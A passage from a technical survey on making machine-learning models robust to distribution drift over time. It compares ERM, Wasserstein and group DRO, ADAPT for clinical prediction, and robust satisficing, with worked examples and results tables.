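| Small perceptron | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained and frozen | 66% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |

The networks that fitted a period best also lost accuracy fastest. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features the networks use. Maps of which pixels influenced the decisions show that the convolutional network relied mainly on small areas around the eyes, while the perceptron used the whole picture, including the background. They think precise features like the convolutional network's separate the classes well within a period, but are the first to stop being predictive when hairstyles, clothing and image quality change.

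They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust in use. This holds if robustness is measured by decay, but not if it is measured by accuracy in later years. The large convolutional network had one of the largest decays but was still the most accurate of the 21 architectures in later years, 17 points ahead of the small perceptron. Decay has the same weakness as the gap in TableShift, since a model that is never very accurate has little accuracy to lose.

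Over long periods, though, fast decay can reverse the ranking. Holzinger and Colletti also trained models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. Trained only on data from the first half of 2014, a network that processes words in order had a squared error of 0.79 at the cut-off, and a simpler one that ignores word order had 0.84. On all later reviews, up to 2023, the simpler network did better, with an error of 0.97 against 1.07. For models trained up to the first half of 2017, the network that uses word order still had the lower error, 0.77 against 0.81. How much decay matters therefore depends on how long a model will be used before retraining.

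The choice of architecture hardly mattered on research papers. Nearly all the architectures lost about 3 points, probably because they all started from the same pretrained language representation, which already covered most of the vocabulary.

Another limit is that the study does not fully separate the effects of size and architecture. Of the two perceptrons in the table, the large one decayed almost as fast as the small convolutional network. Decay also depends on how hard the cut-off year's portraits are to classify. When trained on portraits up to 1978, the large convolutional network classified 85.9% of that year's portraits correctly and 91.4% of later ones, so its decay was negative.

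Holzinger and Colletti compared architectures and did not test robust training, but their explanation suggests testing whether adversarial training slows the decay in accuracy. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that are informative but easy to disturb. If those are also the features that change most over the decades, adversarial training should lower accuracy at first but slow its decay. If they are different features, it would only lower accuracy. The study does not show which is true.

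### The missing experiments

Few studies test adversarial training or Wasserstein DRO directly on time-ordered data. The closest for adversarial training is *REPLICANT* (2026), which followed malware detectors over three years. It found that resistance to attacks and adaptation to drift were largely separate, and that no earlier strategy improved both.

Most experiments on Wasserstein DRO still use synthetic shifts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) is typical. For image classification, it covers parts of images, corrupts their corners or adds noise to the pixels, and it also changes some labels. In a regression experiment with squared loss, the robust method reduced the error by 9.7% when the probability of a shift was zero and by 4.8% when it was 25%. The benefit was greatest without a shift, which suggests that much of it came from ordinary regularisation.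 Experiments like this cannot show how the method would perform under natural shifts, such as changes in fashion over ten years.

Keehan and colleagues design Wasserstein DRO for drifting data, but they mainly compare ways of weighting old observations, so it remains unclear how much the robustness itself contributes.

The existing benchmarks therefore give little reason to expect that a standard uncertainty set, with a radius chosen on unshifted data, will beat ERM on a natural shift. They leave open whether worst-case training helps against gradual drift, because Taori and colleagues studied photographs from different collections and video frames a moment apart, the tabular studies mostly compared places and groups of people, and Wild-Time tested only group DRO.

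A better experiment would keep the architecture fixed and change only the training objective. With the yearbook portraits, for example, one could train on the years up to 1970, choose the radius by accuracy on 1971–1980, retrain with that radius on all the data up to 1980, and test on later years. ERM should get the same tuning and retraining, including the option of giving recent years more weight. The radius would then reflect a real decade of drift, and any remaining difference would be due to the worst-case objective.

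## Building uncertainty sets from past drift

Past drift can determine both the radius of an uncertainty set and which distributions the set contains. A hospital with ten years of records can see how the link between diagnoses and outcomes has changed, and prepare for similar changes without preparing for every other distribution at the same distance.

### Mixtures of past models

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method of this kind, called ADAPT, for clinical predictions. It needs a small labelled sample from the current year. From earlier years it needs only the coefficients of fitted models, so nobody has to pass on old patient records. The method has three steps:

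1. Fit a separate model, such as a logistic regression, to each year's data. For the current year, use half of the sample and hold out the rest.
2. Form every weighted average of the yearly coefficients, and keep those whose loss on the held-out data is at most τ. The resulting set $C(\tau)$ contains the plausible future relations between inputs and outcome.
3. Choose the coefficients β that solve

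$$\min_\beta\;\max_{\beta'\in C(\tau)}\;\mathbb E_{\beta'}\big[\ell(\beta;x,y)-\ell(\beta_0;x,y)\big].$$

Here β′ generates the future outcomes, and $\beta_0$ is the model fitted to the current year alone. The inputs keep their current distribution, so the set contains only concept shift. The threshold τ lies halfway between the held-out loss of $\beta_0$ and that of the best mixture of past models. Subtracting the loss of $\beta_0$ keeps the worst case from being dominated by a future in which outcomes are hard for any model to predict.

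A second-order approximation of the loss gives a direct solution. ADAPT chooses the member of $C(\tau)$ closest to $\beta_0$, using a distance determined by the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a model has one risk factor, whose coefficient was 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in past years. A small current sample gives an estimate of 1.4, but 1.0 fits the held-out data best. The excess loss is the squared distance from 1.0, which is 0.16 for the current estimate and 0.04 for the best past mixture, 0.8. The threshold is therefore 0.10, the set runs from 0.68 to 1.32, and ADAPT's estimate is 1.32. This is better than 1.4 for every future coefficient in the set.

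If a larger sample gives 1.1 instead, the excess loss is only 0.01 and the set includes the current estimate. ADAPT then returns 1.1, because no other model can beat the current one if nothing changes. ADAPT therefore departs from the current year's model only when some mixture of past models fits the held-out data better. In simulations by Xiong and colleagues, ADAPT converged to the current year's model as the current sample grew.

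### Predicting suicide attempts

The main test used the records of 412,943 patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. The models predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within a year of a randomly chosen visit, from 103 features such as diagnoses and medications, together with age, gender and race. The data span a change in the diagnostic coding system and the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and also tested them on patients at Duke University's hospitals.

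They compared ADAPT with four alternatives. One uses only the current year's data, and another pools all years. TransGLM pulls the current model towards similar past ones. Maximin optimises for the worst case over all mixtures of the yearly models, measuring loss relative to a model whose coefficients are all zero. In the example above, maximin would choose 0.4, the mixture closest to zero.

The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The middle columns show the average AUC of models trained in earlier years and tested on 2020 data. The last column compares eight-year-old models with new ones trained by the same method in the test year. It shows the drop in AUC as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

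| Method | Tested in training year | Tested in 2020 | Tested in 2020 at Duke | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

ADAPT had the highest AUC in all three tests. Maximin lost least over eight years, but its models were poor from the start.

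The last column in effect compares ADAPT with yearly retraining. After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% of its advantage over guessing. For a new model with an AUC of 0.815, that means a fall in AUC of about 0.008 after two years, and the eight-year loss is about 0.024. Retraining every year would still give better predictions, but the gain over the first two years is small. Xiong and colleagues argue that frequent retraining is impractical in hospitals because of regulatory hurdles and the cost of expert labels and computation.

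Part of this loss comes from sample size rather than drift, because the older models learned from fewer patients. The hospital group's data include 14,380 patients for 2010 and 38,474 for 2020. ADAPT's advantage over the current-year model was 0.052 both in the training year and in 2020, which suggests that much of it comes from more stable estimates. Its advantage over pooling grew from 0.015 to 0.035, which is better evidence of resistance to drift, although the two averages cover different test years.

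The simulations provide weaker evidence. Apart from random shocks and one abrupt break, each period's coefficients were mixtures of earlier ones, which is close to what ADAPT assumes.

### The direction of change

*Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends group DRO to account for the direction of change. The task is to recommend new items, such as clothes or short videos, that no user has interacted with yet. The model must judge these items by features such as thumbnail images, which change over time. Group DRO alone would focus on the kind of item with the highest loss, even if that kind is disappearing.

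Their method sorts past items into groups with similar features and divides past interactions into periods. At each training step, it raises the weight of groups with a high score:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_j+\lambda\; g_j\cdot\sum_{e}e^{\,p e}\sum_i g_{i,e}.$$

Here $L_j$ is the average loss of group $j$, $g_j$ is the gradient of that loss, and $g_{i,e}$ is the gradient for group $i$ in period $e$. The first term is the worst-case term from group DRO. The second is large if a training step on group $j$ would also reduce the losses of all groups, especially in recent periods. With $p=1$ and three periods, the latest period gets 67% of the weight and the earliest 9%.

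Suppose λ is 0.5. A group with a loss of 0.9 and a second term of 0.1, meaning that training on it does little for recent data, scores 0.5. A group with a loss of 0.6 and a second term of 0.7 scores 0.65. The temporal method therefore favours the second group, whereas Group DRO would favour the first. But the second term only emphasises recent data and does not extrapolate the trend, so it cannot prepare the model for kinds of item that have not yet appeared.

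Two of the three data sets in the experiments were split by date. The table shows the effect of each term on recommendations of new items. It gives the share of the new items a user later chose that were among the model's top 20 recommendations:

| Training | Amazon clothing | Short videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.35% | 6.23% |
| Worst-case term only | 1.60% | 6.22% |
| Direction term only | 1.57% | 6.87% |
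| Both terms | 1.66% | 7.61% |

On the videos, the worst-case term did nothing by itself but helped when combined with the direction term. The choice of recommender also mattered, since a different one without robust training reached 9.28% on new videos. The method with both terms still did poorly when shifts were large. Lin and colleagues divided users into three groups by how much the features of their videos had changed. The share across old and new videos was 13.2% for the group with the least change and 1.4% for the group with the most.

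### Shifts with named causes

Experts can name plausible changes instead of inferring them from data. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses sets defined this way to evaluate a finished model. The user specifies which conditional probabilities may change and by how much, and the method searches for the combination of changes that most harms the model's performance.

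In one example, doctors order a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A model can therefore predict disease partly from whether a doctor ordered the test, and a new testing policy could make it less accurate. Thams and colleagues represent the policy change by adding a number δ to the log-odds of testing. If δ is the same for every patient and can range from −2 to 2, the testing rate can range from 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick ones.

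A less specific set can include absurd policies. Suppose the adversary can select any 20% of the healthy patients and any 20% of the sick ones. The adversary can then choose only healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not, so the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

To find the worst δ, the method approximates the expected loss by a quadratic function:

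$$\mathbb E_\delta[\ell]\approx \mathbb E[\ell]+\delta^\top a+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top B\,\delta.$$

$a$ and $B$ can be estimated from the training distribution. For a uniform change in testing, $a$ is the average covariance between the loss and whether a test is ordered, among patients with the same disease status. If the model's loss is higher for tested patients, a small increase in testing raises the expected loss. Fast algorithms can maximise the quadratic function under a limit on the length of δ, but the approximation is less accurate for larger shifts.

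Thams and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces. The adversary could change 31 probabilities, such as how often older women are bald or young women wear lipstick. The worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while the method had predicted 86.3%. In a typical case, none of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. But the uncertainty set cannot represent a change in how faces with given attributes look, such as one caused by a new camera.

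### Loss in the target environment

A guarantee for the worst distribution in a set does not directly show how well the model will do on the distribution that actually arises. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the model's excess loss under this deployment distribution, $Q$. The excess loss is the model's expected loss under $Q$ minus the smallest expected loss that any candidate model could have there.

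Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the training distribution $P$ and $Q$, and let $L$ be the most that any model's loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Apart from sampling error and a term that is the same for both methods, the bounds are

$$\text{ERM: } L\,D,\qquad\qquad \text{DRO: } L\,\max(D-r,\,0)+\Lambda_r.$$

The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the most an adversary with radius $r$ could raise the loss of the model that is best under $P$. A larger radius brings the set closer to $Q$ but increases the penalty. Suppose that $D$ is 0.5, $L$ is 2 and $\Lambda_r$ equals $r$. The DRO bound is 1.0 at radius 0, 0.75 at 0.25 and 0.5 at 0.5. Beyond that, the set already contains $Q$, so a larger radius only increases the penalty, and the bound rises to 1.0 at radius 1.

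With unlimited data, the DRO bound also applies to ERM at any radius, so it does not prove that DRO does better. ERM then selects the model that is best under $P$. Moving from $P$ to the distribution in the set closest to $Q$ raises that model's loss by at most $\Lambda_r$, and moving the rest of the way to $Q$ adds at most $L\max(D-r,0)$.

### Robust satisficing

With DRO, the practitioner chooses how far the distribution may move. With robust satisficing, a method that Daniel Long and colleagues introduced in 2023, she chooses an acceptable loss τ on the training data. The method then finds the model with the smallest $k$ for which

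$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

The number $k$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can grow beyond τ as the distribution moves away from the training data. The guarantee covers every distribution but weakens with distance.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a loss of $|1-xz|$. The practitioner chooses a multiplier $x$ between 0 and 1 to bring $xz$ as close to 1 as possible, where $z$ is a reading. All the training readings are 1. ERM chooses $x=1$, as does DRO with any radius below 1. If a loss of 0.6 is acceptable, robust satisficing chooses $x=0.4$, which has a fragility of 0.4, compared with 1 for $x=1$.

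| Readings in deployment | Loss with $x=1$ | Loss with $x=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| −2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The smaller multiplier does much better under large shifts but has a loss of 0.6 when nothing changes.

For many convex problems, the two methods can produce the same decisions if the practitioner chooses $r$ and $\tau$ to match. Li and colleagues therefore ask which method makes better use of partial knowledge about the shift.

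If the practitioner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, she can set the DRO radius to $D$, which removes the first term of the DRO bound. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set τ to the worst loss of the ERM solution within distance $D$. The penalties of the two methods are then about equal, but the bound for robust satisficing has an additional term $kD$, so DRO has the smaller bound. In a simulation of a newsvendor with two products and 500 random directions of shift, DRO had lower costs overall, and robust satisficing did worse than ERM.

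In that simulation, the adversary could choose only normal distributions with different means. If it could choose any distribution in the Wasserstein set, it could raise the cost of every order by the same amount, so DRO and ERM would give the same order quantities. Restricting the adversary to plausible shifts therefore changes the decision here as well as the guarantee.

If she knows the direction of the shift but not its size, she can guess a target distribution, set $r$ to its distance from $P$, and set τ to the ERM solution's loss on it. Robust satisficing then has the smaller bound if $r$ is small enough. For example, if its fragility is half of $L$, it is sufficient for $r$ to be at most half the true distance.

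Li and colleagues simulated this case with ten stores whose demand rises. The stores can order stock in advance, move it between them or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When the guess was much too small, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing cost least. When the guess was too large and advance stock cost 5 per unit, the stores ordered so much under DRO that it cost more than ERM. When advance stock cost 20 per unit, DRO could be cheaper than robust satisficing.

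However, DRO and robust satisficing both reduce the known direction to a single number, so the DRO set still extends equally far in the opposite direction. In the newsvendor simulation, both tended to order more of the product with the costlier shortages. When demand rose mainly for the other product, robust satisficing quickly became worse than ERM as the guess grew, and DRO also became worse than ERM when the guess was far too large.

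### An ensemble tested on later news

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) applies robust satisficing to a weighted average of several existing models' predictions. It measures distance by the KL divergence between label frequencies, so the method covers only label shift.

Their temporal test uses headlines from HuffPost, a news site, in nine categories. They chose weights for eight language models on articles from 2012 to 2015 and tested the combination on later ones:

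| Method | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.8% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Group DRO | 76.1% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| Robust satisficing ensemble | 77.2% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The new method did slightly better than ERM every year, while group DRO did worse. But accuracy rose over time for both ERM and the new method, so this is a weak test of resistance to drift. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so they may have been trained on text written during the test years. Only the eight weights depended on the earlier articles. Another form of robust satisficing had the same overall accuracy as ERM, 78.1%, so the new method's small gain may come from its other features.

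Experiments with artificial label shifts show more clearly that the protection reduces accuracy when the shift is small. On film reviews with five grades, the ensemble was 48.0% accurate without a shift, compared with 52.9% for ERM. When every test review came from the hardest grade, the ensemble was 36.3% accurate and ERM 28.3%. ERM was still ahead when 31% of the test distribution had moved to the hardest grade, but fell behind at 45%. Cetinkaya and colleagues advise choosing a τ close to the ERM loss when little shift is likely.

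### When drift leaves the set

ADAPT's mixtures cannot extend beyond the yearly models. If the coefficient in the earlier example has risen steadily from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and now 1.0, and the current estimate is accurate, the set runs from 0.86 to 1.0. If the trend continues, next year's value will be 1.2, which is outside the set. ADAPT is therefore better suited to relations that fluctuate or return to earlier values than to steady drift, even though steady drift is easier to predict.

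Past changes are also an uncertain guide to the radius. If a practitioner sets the radius to the largest of ten past yearly changes, the next change has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, even if the changes are independent and their distribution stays the same. The chance that at least one of the next five yearly changes exceeds it is 1 in 3. Both chances are higher if drift is speeding up. The guarantees of Keehan and colleagues assume that the practitioner knows a limit on the distance from each past distribution to the next. Past data cannot establish that limit with certainty.

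A narrow set can also give false assurance, because removing distributions from a set can only lower its worst-case loss. In the five-year forecast, ruling out changes in spread reduced the certified loss from 2.25 to 1.25, but if the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, the actual loss is 2.25. Thams and colleagues warn that their worst-case loss can be misleadingly low if the specified shifts omit important changes. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an event like a new pandemic would require other strategies.

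The set can be checked by building it from data up to some past year and seeing whether the coefficients for later years fall inside it. The AUC results for ADAPT do not show whether they do, because a model can rank patients well even when the later coefficients lie outside the set.

Retraining can adjust a model to changes outside the uncertainty set, but only after enough new labels arrive. A hospital could combine the two approaches by rerunning ADAPT each year, since ADAPT needs only the old coefficients and a small new sample.
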